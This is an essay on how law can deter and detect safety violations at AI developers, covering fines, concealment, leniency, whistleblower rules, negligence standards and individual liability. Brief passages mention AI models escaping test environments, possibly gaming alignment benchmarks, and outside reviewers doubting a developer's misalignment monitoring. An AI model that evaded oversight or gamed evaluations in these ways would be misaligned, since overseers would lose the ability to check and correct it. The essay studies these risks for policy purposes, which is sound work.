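Hiding a violation usually has a cost, which helps to deter it. Suppose a manager must spend time and favours worth $500,000 to halve the chance of discovery. With a $5 million fine, skipping the test and hiding the omission costs the manager $1.5 million on average, less than the $2 million bonus. A $7.5 million fine raises the average cost to $2 million, which cancels the bonus. If hiding cost $1 million or more, the original $5 million fine would be enough.

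In Gary Becker's theory, the best policy is very large fines and few inspectors, because inspectors cost money and fines do not. Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) showed that the highest possible fine isn't necessarily best once offenders can pay to lower their chance of being caught, since that spending is wasteful for society. Later papers find exceptions. Langlais's *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* finds that the maximum fine is still best if offenders' efforts to hide respond more to how often the state punishes than to how severely. Tabbach (2010) finds in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* that if prison is the only punishment, terms should still be as long as possible.

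*Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows that a larger fine can even increase the number of violations. This could happen, for example, if the cost of hiding is fixed, because a person who has paid it may as well commit more violations. Suppose the manager can skip the test before two releases, one with a $2 million bonus and one with a $1 million bonus. The manager can also pay $1.8 million to disable the firm's monitoring, which cuts the chance of discovery from 40% to 10% for each skipped test.

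| Fine per violation | Average gain from skipping the first test openly | Average gain from skipping both and disabling monitoring | Manager's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $0.8 million | $0.6 million | Skip one test |
| $5 million | $0 | $0.2 million | Skip both tests |
| $7 million | −$0.8 million | −$0.2 million | Run both tests |

Raising the fine from $3 million to $5 million makes things worse by doubling the number of skipped tests. If the regulator could raise it to $7 million, no tests would be skipped.

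### How staff can hide a violation

The simplest way to avoid an alarming test result is not to run the test. If the law requires the test, an inspector can ask for the result and find that it is missing, but an inspector may have no reason to expect a result if the law lets the developer choose which tests to run.

Narrowing the test is harder to detect because it leaves a record that looks like compliance. A team under pressure to release may prefer a version of the test that the model is likely to pass, and may not think of this as concealment.

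Staff can also keep their conclusions out of writing. Lawyers commonly advise this, and Sanchirico cites a manual in which the railway Union Pacific told accident investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence". But people keep records because memory is poor, so a team that avoids keeping them works less well. At an AI developer, engineers building a new model may never learn what worried the testers of the previous one.

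Reports can also become milder as they pass up through management, without anyone lying. For example, an engineer writes that a model might help an attacker, a manager calls this a residual concern, and the executive who approves the release sees a green box on a slide. If the law punishes executives only when they knew about a danger, executives have a reason not to ask for the original report.

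Concealment is especially harmful in an emergency because it occupies people who could be limiting the damage. According to the government's account of the Enron case, Arthur Andersen told auditors who were already struggling with Enron's accounting problems to prioritize the firm's document policy, and they then deleted emails at at least three times the usual rate. Engineers who discover that a model has escaped its test environment could face a similar choice between containing it and protecting themselves.

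Sanchirico prefers measures that make violations harder to hide by exploiting people's poor memories and the ease with which their agreements to keep quiet break down. For example, investigators could question staff separately, and a developer could automatically send its test logs to a store that its managers can't alter. Tabbach and Nussim, in *Controlling Avoidance*, likewise find that regulating the means of concealment in advance, where feasible, reduces the incentive to conceal. A rule against releasing a model without a signed test record would do this, because a missing record would itself be a violation.

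### Penalties for the cover-up

The state can also punish concealment directly, through laws against obstruction and false statements. Sanchirico objects that people then try to cover up the concealment too. For example, the rapper Lil' Kim lied to a grand jury about a shooting, then denied at her perjury trial that she had lied.

A bigger penalty for cover-ups may not help. Suppose the state raises the fine for any cover-up from $400,000 to $1 million. An offender can spend another $1,000 on hiding the first cover-up, which lowers the chance of a fine for it by two percentage points but adds a one-point chance of a fine for the second cover-up. The increase adds $6,000 in expected fines for each percentage point of risk. The benefit of the extra effort therefore rises by $12,000 and its cost by only $6,000, so the offender hides more.

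Penalties for hiding a violation can still deter the violation itself, because they raise the expected penalty for anyone who plans to commit it and hide it. Suppose the release manager faces a $5 million fine for skipping the test and another $5 million for hiding it. A manager who hides the skipped test has a 20% chance of losing $10 million, an expected penalty of $2 million. A manager who doesn't hide it has a 40% chance of losing $5 million, which is also $2 million, so hiding no longer lowers the expected penalty.

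Under this arrangement, a manager who hides a violation loses as much as they would under a single $10 million fine, but one who admits it keeps half their wealth. The arrangement also helps when prosecutors can prove the cover-up but not the violation. If the first fine would already ruin someone, only the threat of prison adds any deterrence.

The conviction of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, shows how American law applies this threat. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion, reproduced in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Uber over a 2014 data breach when hackers broke in again in October 2016. They used the same kind of digital key as in the 2014 breach and downloaded the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Sullivan had recently testified to the FTC about how Uber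 encrypted its data.

Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan and colleagues tracked down the hackers, and Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign an agreement that described the theft as security research. Sullivan also approved statements to the FTC that the company's stored data were encrypted, although the breach had shown that some were not. In 2017 he misled Uber's new chief executive about the breach. The chief executive found out, dismissed Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

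A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. Obstruction carries up to five years in prison. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its *Order List* (2026) for June 29.

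Sullivan's lawyers argued on appeal that the jury might have convicted him for staying silent when he had no personal duty to speak. The Ninth Circuit held that the jury must also have found that he caused Uber, which did have a duty to disclose, to withhold the information. An employee who makes an AI developer withhold required information from a federal investigation could therefore be guilty of obstruction even though the duty belongs to the company. The court did not decide whether silence alone would have been a crime.

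The government punished Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, for what he did after the breach, not for failing to prevent it. That gives security chiefs a reason to report an incident, whereas a penalty for the incident itself would give them a reason to hide it. Sullivan said in his request for a rehearing that the government had never before prosecuted an individual over a company's handling of a cyber incident, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025). One case with no prison term may not have changed security chiefs' behavior much, and some may have responded by writing less down.

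### Leniency for those who report

When both the firm and the manager are liable for a skipped safety test, both have a reason to conceal it. With a $2 billion fine on the firm and a $10 million fine on the manager, for example, both lose if either one reports it. If only one were liable, the other could report the violation without risking a fine.

The state can discourage concealment by reducing penalties for people who report their own violations. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell explained why this works in their 1994 paper *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. If violators who report pay slightly less than the expected penalty for staying silent, they will report, and the deterrent will remain almost as strong. The state saves the cost of investigating them, and risk-averse people trade a small chance of a ruinous penalty for a smaller, certain one.

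In the example, a manager who hides the skipped test spends $500,000 on hiding it and has a 20% chance of a $10 million fine, so the violation costs $2.5 million on average. If managers who report paid a fine of $2.4 million instead, this manager would confess, and the fine would still exceed the $2 million bonus. The regulator would also learn about the skipped test while the firm could still run it or withdraw the model. Robert Innes extended the theory in 2001 to include what offenders spend on hiding, as this calculation does.

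The scheme works less well when some people hide violations better than others. Suppose another manager can cut the chance of discovery to 10% for the same $500,000. That manager expects to lose only $1.5 million by hiding the violation, and so won't report it if the penalty for confessing is $2.4 million. If the state lowers that penalty to $1.4 million, both managers will report, but then any manager can skip the test, collect $2 million, confess and keep $600,000.

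Firms may also confess to small violations to divert attention from large ones. Sanchirico offers this as one explanation for why the violations that companies disclosed under the US Environmental Protection Agency's self-reporting programme were disproportionately minor. An AI developer that promptly reports that it filed a document late may be honest, or it may hope to discourage the regulator from investigating further.

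Leniency has had its most visible success against price-fixing cartels. In 1993, the United States began offering full amnesty to the first cartel member to report, and extended it to that firm's directors and employees. *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2005) reports that the Justice Department collected more in fines in 1999 alone than in the previous century of American antitrust law, although higher fines also contributed.

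Aubert and colleagues argue for going further and paying employees who report. If *n* employees know about the cartel and the reward is *B*, the firm would have to pay *nB* to keep them all quiet, even though the state would pay only the first person to report.

The same reasoning can apply to a skipped test. If 20 people know about it and the state offers $10 million to the first who reports it with evidence, buying everyone's silence would cost the firm $200 million, which is all it gained by skipping the test. Rewards also give employees a reason to keep evidence they might otherwise destroy. But the model assumes that informants get full leniency and protection from retaliation. Without leniency, a manager who reported the skipped test could have to pay a $10 million fine, which would cancel out the reward.

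It also wouldn't tempt an employee who stands to lose $12 million in unvested shares by reporting. Firms could also respond by telling fewer people about safety problems or by keeping informed staff longer, as Aubert and colleagues predict for cartels. Sharing less information would be a loss at a company where outside teams need to check one another's work.

Leniency for individuals works best alongside leniency for firms. In the cartel model, a firm that decides to betray the cartel can report it and stop paying for silence. In the AI example, a firm that fears one of its 20 informed employees will report has a reason to report first. The Justice Department's corporate policy of March 2026 offers leniency to companies but not to individuals, so it gives only companies an incentive to report first.

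It is less obvious whether the person who organised the violation should qualify for amnesty or a reward. Aubert and colleagues would offer rewards even to instigators, because people would then be wary of any invitation to join a cartel. When they wrote, American policy excluded ringleaders from amnesty, while the European Union had largely dropped that condition in 2002 to strengthen deterrence. Rewarding the release manager who chose to skip the test would be hard to defend in public, but excluding that manager may mean losing the best witness.

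Laboratory evidence supports rewards for whistleblowers, at least for cartels. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues) reports an experiment in which people set prices under different enforcement rules. Leniency deterred more cartels but made those that still formed more stable. With rewards, participants reported cartels systematically and prices fell. However, participants weren't risking their careers, so real employees may be slower to come forward.

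### Reports from controllers, pilots and doctors

Aviation regulators have long offered leniency in exchange for information. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. A pilot who misheard an altitude would qualify, but the release manager would not, because skipping the test was deliberate.

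Denmark's experience suggests that protecting people who report incidents can greatly increase reporting. A 2001 law made incident reports compulsory, confidential and free of punishment. Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before, according to Peter Nørbjerg's 2003 account. The law introduced the duty to report and the protection together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

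Prosecution seems to have reduced incident reporting in the Netherlands. Prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a 1998 near-collision on a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, writes in *Just Culture* (2007) that controllers' incident reports then fell by half. This is a before-and-after comparison in one small workforce, but it fits the theory that prosecution discourages reporting.

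The medical evidence is harder to interpret. Lauris Kaldjian and colleagues surveyed doctors at American teaching hospitals for *Reporting Medical Errors to Improve Patient Safety* (2008). About 92% said they would probably report a hypothetical error that caused major harm, but only about 4% had ever reported such an error. Fear of punishment may explain part of the gap, but many of the doctors may never have made an error that serious, and only 55% knew how to report errors at all. Hospitals could probably close some of the gap by telling doctors how to report.

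These examples mostly concern honest mistakes. Protecting people who report such mistakes weakens deterrence only a little, because nobody planned them. If the state promised the same protection to a manager who deliberately skips a test, the manager could confess without being punished and keep the bonus. Rules for AI developers need to protect an engineer who reports misconfiguring a test environment, but still penalize a manager who decides not to test.

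### Reporting duties and whistleblower protection in AI law

California's 15-day and 24-hour reporting deadlines apply to critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A skipped test that has harmed nobody doesn't meet the definition, so the developer has no duty to report it as an incident. The law keeps incident reports out of public records, which gives developers less reason to avoid filing them, but it doesn't provide for a smaller fine when a company reports itself.

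The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. Because these duties, too, apply only after an incident, a regulator is more likely to hear about a skipped test from an auditor or an employee than from the provider.

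California's frontier act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Employees outside this group have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

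The European Union's whistleblower directive covers reports of AI Act violations. It protects whistleblowers from retaliation and, under certain conditions, from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports about AI security vulnerabilities and violations of federal law. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and employers could not require employees to waive these rights.

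All three protect a whistleblower's job, but none gives immunity to someone who took part in the violation, and none pays a reward. The release manager would have to admit skipping the test to report it. The developer could then dismiss the manager and cite the skipped test as the reason. In California, once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove this kind of defence by clear and convincing evidence. But if the manager broke a safety rule on purpose, the employer has plenty of evidence.

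California's frontier act imposes no fines on employees, so immunity granted by the state would currently be of little use to them. Immunity would matter much more if Congress passed the Hawley–Murphy bill, because without leniency for individuals, the people who know most about a violation would then have the strongest reason to stay silent.

### Violations that change after the firm is caught

A firm that has paid a fine may also change its violation to one the regulator doesn't yet recognise, so that the regulator has to discover it again. Suppose the regulator fines the developer for skipping the test. Before its next release, the developer runs the test on an earlier version of the model. A few months later, it tests the right version but leaves out the hardest tasks.

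*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models enforcement as a repeated game between a regulator and a firm. The regulator first commits to a detection technology. The firm then decides whether to do harm and, if it is caught and sanctioned, whether to pay to redesign the violation. If the size of the sanction is limited, the firm may comply from the start, do harm until the regulator recognises it and then stop, or keep redesigning the violation.

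In this model, AI monitoring can get a firm to stop once caught instead of endlessly redesigning, but only if the regulator invests beyond a certain threshold. Below that threshold, better detection may just create more work, as the regulator keeps catching new versions and the firm keeps producing them. The threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper, which is discouraging for regulators of AI developers.

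False alarms matter as much as detection when people have to review what an AI flags. Suppose a regulator uses AI to check 1,000 test records, of which 20 conceal a violation, and its staff can review 40. If the system catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of the honest records, it produces 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. Staff who review 40 of the 67 alarms at random will find about 11 violations. With perfect detection they would find about 12, but with a false alarm rate of 1% they could review every alarm and find all 18 violations the system caught.

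A field experiment in Chile found that people learn to evade inspectors. *Slippery Fish* (2021) describes a randomised trial in which officials audited vendors who sold illegal fish, while mystery shoppers tracked what the vendors sold. Predictable audits worked less well than unpredictable ones and, more surprisingly, frequent audits worked less well than infrequent ones, because vendors learned to exploit the loopholes. An AI regulator that inspects every developer in the same way before each release would give developers the same opportunity to learn.

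## Violations that turn on judgement

So far, the release manager has either run the month-long test or skipped it. Suppose the law instead requires "reasonable care" before a release and lists no tests. The manager chooses some tests, reads the results, decides the model is safe enough and releases it, but a court may later disagree.

American courts usually ask what a reasonably prudent person in the same job would have done. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains how that might work for AI developers. They could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but courts would not expect them to apply new research that few developers have adopted. Following industry custom would not be a complete defence, because the whole industry might be careless. Choi thinks this standard works well only where people share norms. Software engineers have long tried to define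 "reasonable" development practice, but they remain split into camps, with little evidence that any camp's method is safer.

### Too much care or too little

In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Richard Craswell and John Calfee worked out how people behave when they can't tell how much care a court will require. Every level of care then carries some chance of liability, which falls as care rises. Extra care saves a firm money by making harm less likely and by making a court less likely to blame the firm for any harm that does happen.

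Let *H* be the expected harm and *p* the chance that the firm has to pay for it. If extra care changes these from *H*₁ and *p*₁ to *H*₂ and *p*₂, the firm's expected liability falls by

*p*₁*H*₁ − *p*₂*H*₂ = *p*₁(*H*₁ − *H*₂) + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)*H*₂.

Society benefits only from the harm prevented, *H*₁ − *H*₂. The firm counts a fraction *p*₁ of that benefit, which encourages too little care. But it also gains the second term, the lower chance of paying for the remaining harm, which encourages too much care.

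In the table, each week of testing costs the developer $50 million in delay, and the developer can pay for any harm. The last column assumes victims can trace the harm to the developer only a quarter of the time, which divides every chance of liability by four.

| Weeks of testing | Expected harm | Cost to society | Chance of liability | Firm's cost | Firm's cost if it usually escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
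| 3 | $260 million | $410 million | 80% | $358 million | $202 million |
| 4 | $200 million | $400 million | 40% | $280 million | $220 million |
| 5 | $160 million | $410 million | 10% | $266 million | $254 million |

Four weeks of testing is best for society. But a fifth week lowers the firm's expected liability by 0.4 × $40 million + 0.3 × $160 million = $64 million, so the firm tests for five. If the firm usually escapes liability, a fourth week lowers its expected liability by only 0.2 × $60 million + 0.1 × $200 million = $32 million, so it tests for only three.

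The probability multiplier would raise the damages fourfold, so the firm would again face the situation in the previous column and test for five weeks. Doubling the damages instead would make four weeks the cheapest choice. A regulator who applies the standard multiplier to a vague duty can therefore set the damages too high.

Craswell and Calfee found that people tend to take too much care when they are slightly unsure how a court will judge them. When they are very unsure, they tend to take too little, because extra care hardly changes a verdict that is close to random. Some judgements about frontier AI may be that uncertain.

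### Writing the rule in advance

Legislators could remove much of the uncertainty by specifying the tests. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules, whose requirements lawmakers work out before anyone acts, from standards such as reasonable care, whose requirements a court works out afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work each time someone has to predict what they mean or a court has to apply them. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often and in much the same way.

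Suppose the research behind a testing rule costs $10 million, while a vague standard costs each developer $500,000 per release in lawyers and experts. The savings from the rule cover the research cost after 20 releases, so they would fall short if a new kind of model made the rule obsolete after ten.

A deadline for reporting incidents passes this test easily, since it can stay the same for years. A rule on how to show that a model won't resist human control is much harder to write. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring this. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. Kaplow's framework assumes that someone can work out the right answer, either before or after the event, but on this question a court might do no better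 than a legislature.

### Punishing people who complied

Wrongful findings raise the fine needed to deter a manager, just as they do for a firm. Suppose the regulator examines 40% of releases and fines every manager it catches testing too little, but also wrongly fines one in eight of the compliant managers it examines, or 5% of all compliant managers. The fine must then exceed $2 million / (0.40 − 0.05) = $5.7 million, and at that level a compliant manager's expected loss is $0.29 million per release.

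| Compliant managers wrongly fined, of those examined | Chance of a fine despite complying | Smallest fine that deters | Compliant manager's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $5 million | $0 |
| 1 in 8 | 5% | $5.7 million | $0.29 million |
| 1 in 4 | 10% | $6.7 million | $0.67 million |
| 1 in 2 | 20% | $10 million | $2 million |

If the regulator wrongly finds against more than half of the compliant managers it examines, the necessary fine exceeds everything the manager owns. The risk of a wrongful finding also accumulates across releases. At 5% per release, a manager who handles four releases a year and always complies has a 64% chance of at least one wrongful finding within five years.

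The firm can compensate the manager through higher pay. About $410,000 per release would be enough for a manager as risk-averse as in the earlier examples, which is trivial compared with a $200 million gain. Insurance would be cheaper. Polinsky and Shavell would allow employees to buy it, or firms to indemnify them, provided that the firm and employee together pay for the full harm. The state frontier laws fall far short of that condition.

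Delay can cost a firm far more than higher pay would. Suppose an extra month of testing, beyond anything the law requires, would cut the risk of a wrongful finding against a manager from 5% to 2%. The extra month would be worth about $170,000 to the manager but would cost the firm $200 million. Polinsky and Shavell, who otherwise favour a negligence rule for employees, warn that legal errors can lead employees to take excessive care or avoid worthwhile activities, and that risk aversion makes both problems worse.

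Doctors seem to react this way. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly heart patients in American states that had directly limited malpractice liability. The limits reduced medical spending by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications, which suggests that doctors had been ordering treatment partly to protect themselves.

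Careful people may also refuse jobs that involve approving releases. A wealthy engineer can move to a team without that duty, and the role may then go to someone who worries less about being fined or about the model's risks. Nobody has measured this effect at AI developers.

Some of the delay might be useful, because developers that race one another probably release too early and a nervous manager would slow them down. In the testing example, the fifth week costs $50 million and prevents $40 million of harm, so it is wasteful. If the danger is five times as great as assumed, that week prevents $200 million of harm and is well worth the cost. Experts could easily disagree by that much, so a court can't be sure which managers are too cautious.

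Courts normally ask how likely it is that the defendant broke the law. Kaplow later argued in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that the amount of evidence they demand should depend on how many harmful acts a lower threshold would deter and how many useful ones it would discourage. People have reason to fear a low threshold only if their conduct could pass for a violation. Release managers do, because a sound release and a premature one can look alike until something goes wrong.

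### Judging with hindsight

A decision tends to look worse than it was once something has gone wrong. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who learn how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Negligence suits are especially exposed to it because, as Choi notes, a plaintiff can't sue over risky conduct that injured nobody, so the jury always knows that harm followed.

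Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects a legal judgement in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. A second group received the same information and also learned that a flood had happened. In that group, 57% judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Telling people to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

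If courts found compliant managers liable at those two rates, the smallest fine that deters would rise from $6.6 million to $11.6 million, which is more than the manager has. This estimate is crude because the flood case in the experiment was a close call, and some real cases are clearer. But managers most need to know what the law requires when a case is close.

A regulator that reviews a release before any harm has occurred avoids this bias, but it may excuse a reckless release because it has not yet caused harm.

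### A risk report that divided its reviewers

Anthropic's safety case shows how hard these judgements are, even for experts. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as they stood on July 15. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. That rating rests on a chain of claims graded by likelihood. For example, the company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations, and only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did.

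Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for the evaluator METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

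*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, reaches a similar position through different reasoning. It accepts the "low" rating but rejects several of the steps behind it, including the claim that Anthropic's list of eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe is sufficient.

If an executive had signed the report and the law required reasonable care in assessing risk, a prosecutor could quote METR's reviewers on the quality of the evidence, and the defence could quote them on the conclusion. The court would have to decide whether the duty was to reach a sound conclusion or to have good enough grounds for it. If the duty was to have good grounds, the executive might reply that no company has a reliable method for ruling out misalignment. The prosecutor could answer that a company without such a method shouldn't have built the model. They would then be disputing whether anyone should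 be developing such models yet, which negligence law does little to settle.

A court judging the person who approved a model's release should also ignore evidence that emerged afterwards, whether it helps or hurts the defendant. For example, in May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier argument by Anthropic that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR found the company's evidence inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release.

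Applying a written threshold still requires judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The same August report disclosed a lapse that would be far easier to judge. Anthropic has filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. They did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A court could use logs to check whether a filter was running, but it would still have to find out who knew the filters were off.

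### Knowledge, recklessness and deliberate ignorance

Legislators could reduce wrongful findings by punishing individuals only for knowing or reckless violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An executive who honestly believed the evidence was good enough would not be liable.

This protection also makes guilty people harder to convict. Suppose it cuts the chance of a wrongful finding from 5% to 1%, but prosecutors can prove the necessary state of mind against only 15% of violators instead of 40%. The fine must then exceed $2 million / (0.15 − 0.01) = $14.3 million, which the manager can't pay. To deter violations, the state would need better evidence or the threat of prison. Where prison is the sanction, the higher threshold is probably still worth having, because a wrongful conviction can take years of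 an innocent person's life.

Critics reply that a recklessness standard rewards ignorance, since a manager who never opens the test results can't consciously disregard them. American courts partly address this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the doctrine requires a defendant to believe a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. That would cover a manager who tells the testers to stop sending results, but not an executive who sees only a reassuring slide because colleagues softened all the warnings before they reached the executive.

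It would be better to make ignorance itself a violation. The law could require a named person to commission the tests, read the full results and sign a record of doing so. British financial regulators impose a looser duty on senior managers to take "reasonable steps", though having to judge what is reasonable brings back some of the uncertainty.

### Process duties and safe harbours

Process duties like these are easy to check, so courts would seldom punish someone who complied. A legislature could also require a second opinion from outside the release team and a written answer to every objection. But people can follow a procedure and still make a bad decision. Anthropic wrote a 186-page report and let outside experts review it, which would satisfy most process duties. The reviewers still found the evidence inadequate.

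A safe harbour goes further by guaranteeing that anyone who meets a stated requirement won't be liable. If four weeks of testing guaranteed immunity in the earlier example, the firm would pay $200 million for four weeks and $250 million for five, so it would have no reason to test for longer than that. This would be true even when early results looked alarming, unless the safe harbour excluded people who knew of a specific danger.

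Someone has to decide what earns the protection. Developers who write the requirement can change it when it becomes inconvenient. The August report revised Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. thezvi considers the first change acceptable but worries that the second is too narrow, and expects any frontier developer to adjust a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed. The government would need a consensus to write the requirement, and that consensus may not exist. According to Choi, America's standards agency, NIST, acknowledges in its risk management framework that there is no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risks.

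Choi suggests borrowing the standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers, who are liable only if they depart from an established custom of their profession. A doctor who follows a recognised minority school of thought is not liable, even if most colleagues disagree. Courts could still punish practices that nobody defends, and Choi proposes compiling a list of the worst ones, as cybersecurity bodies have begun to do. This standard is weak for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers. If they all cut testing to a week to keep up with each other, that becomes the custom, and employees who follow it would be protected from liability.

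### Expert panels

A panel of specialists could decide whether informed people might defend a release. A panel would be less likely to err than a single expert. If each of five experts had an independent 20% chance of condemning a compliant manager, a majority would do so only about 6% of the time. Real experts are not independent, however, because they read the same papers and may share the same blind spots.

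Experts also suffer from hindsight bias. For *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases. Some saw a version with a temporary injury to the patient, and others saw an otherwise identical version with a permanent one. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one. A panel could try to avoid this bias by reading only documents written before the outcome, but its members would already have heard of any real catastrophe.

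Panels also need access and independence. The October review of Anthropic's report was relatively lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the company's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. These limits may be acceptable for voluntary advice, but a panel whose findings could end someone's career would need the power to demand logs and question staff.

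### Punishing only dishonesty

The narrowest option is to punish individuals only for lying about what they did or knew. A manager who tests for one week but tells the regulator the testing lasted four has made a false statement that test logs can disprove. Courts don't have to decide how much testing was enough, and a careful manager who tells the truth faces little risk of punishment.

Statements about why something happened are less clear-cut, because honest people change their minds. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes a critic who says Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' intrusions into outside systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Unless the people who wrote the letter had contrary evidence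 at the time, they were mistaken rather than dishonest. If they could go to prison for the mistake, they would have a reason to defend it instead of correcting it, so such a law should protect prompt corrections.

An honesty duty alone would let a reckless manager escape liability by saying very little. Legislators can prevent that by adding a process duty, which would require the manager to sign a statement of which tests ran, their results and who objected. The manager would be personally liable for omitting or fabricating any of this. If the statement was honest but the decision was careless, the firm would pay a fine, so a court that misjudged whether the decision was careless would cost shareholders money without sending anyone to prison.

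## Which people to hold liable

Several people at a large developer could be required to sign the statement about which tests it ran. An engineer runs the tests, and a safety lead interprets the results. The release manager decides whether to launch. The chief executive sets the launch date and the release manager's bonus, and the directors appoint the chief executive.

The table gives invented figures for these roles at the developer worth $100 billion. Everyone gains from an early release through their shares, and the release manager also gets the $2 million bonus. The last column divides each person's gain by the 10% chance that the regulator discovers a skipped test without help.

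| Person | Knows | Controls | Shares | Gain from skipping the test | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Whether the test ran and what it found | Own work | $2 million | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Safety lead | How far to trust the results | Advice, perhaps a veto | $5 million | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Release manager | Whether testing is complete | The release | $5 million | About $2 million | About $20 million |
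| Chief executive | What managers report | Launch dates, budgets, bonuses | $2 billion | $4 million | $40 million |
| Director | What the chief executive reports | The chief executive's job and pay | $10 million | $20,000 | $200,000 |

The release manager has only $10 million, so no fine they could pay is large enough to deter them. The chief executive could pay a $40 million fine 50 times over, so the state could deter them without threatening prison, unless the board raised the chief executive's pay to cover the risk.

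The low figures for the engineer and the safety lead are misleading because they leave out what each would lose by refusing an order. If an engineer would lose $1 million in unvested shares by refusing to approve an untested model, the fine would have to exceed $10 million. When the state threatens junior staff, its threat competes with their employer's, and the employer can act sooner.

The weak point in the case for punishing chief executives is that often nobody told them a safety test had been skipped. Directors know even less, since they meet only a few times a year. They can rarely stop a particular release, but they can refuse to pay bonuses for meeting launch dates and can have the safety lead report to them directly.

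### Many hands and convenient culprits

In a large team, so many people may contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) calls this the "many hands" problem. AI agents make it worse because they may act in ways that neither their developer nor their user foresaw.

Spreading a decision across a team also weakens deterrence. If the firm monitors itself and one manager clearly chose to skip the test, that manager faces a 40% chance of a sanction, so a $5 million fine offsets the $2 million bonus. If eight people attended the meetings and the regulator can attribute the decision to only one of them, more or less at random, the manager's risk falls to 5% and the fine needed rises to $40 million. Fining all eight would restore the 40% risk but also punish anyone who had argued for running the test.

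Prosecutors may charge only the person closest to the accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and did not charge its engineers, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, but they charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Federal accident investigators blamed the driver too, but also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers.

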